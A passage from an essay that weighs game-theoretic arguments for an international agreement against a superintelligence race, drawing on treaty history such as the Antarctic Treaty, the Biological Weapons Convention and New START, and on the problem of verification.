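With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even a government that deeply distrusts its rival might put the chance higher than that.

The argument does show that a prize which may destroy the winner is worth much less than it looks, so the $740 billion does not by itself prove that governments would refuse a deal. Both sides would also have reason to want a way to reassure each other even if the dangers were uncertain. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, so even a mistaken belief could lead one state to attack another's data centres.

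The argument is much weaker on whether governments would keep to the deal. The low bar for trust depends on the zero in the top right corner, which is the score for holding back while the rival races. But if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, being left behind is a catastrophe. If that score is changed to minus 100 and the others stay the same, a government needs to be about 93% sure its rival will hold back before it does so itself. So the assumption that makes the race frightening also makes it riskier to trust a rival. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, a government would choose to race if it saw a 10% risk of losing control of its own AI and a 20% chance that its rival would build one if the government held back.

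The governments involved in Antarctica were never in this position. Australia could tolerate Soviet scientists at Mirny because misjudging them for a year or two would have done it very little harm. The fear Heap described was strong enough to get governments to sign the treaty, but they could still be patient with one another.

Governments also have to share the fear, and they do not yet share it enough. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An accident could create it quickly, but might equally convince each government that it needs to get ahead of the others.

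Even shared fear does not reliably keep countries to a treaty they have signed. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and went on secretly making biological weapons. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine, though nuclear war was no less frightening than before. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits on warheads, so fear may have preserved some restraint, but without inspections it was harder for other governments to tell whether Russia was keeping to those limits.

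Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument depends on verification, and they are optimistic about it because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe think almost the opposite about AI in general. For now, Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and use the same kind of chips for both. A secret government project might be easier to tell apart from civilian AI, but the government would also be trying to hide it.
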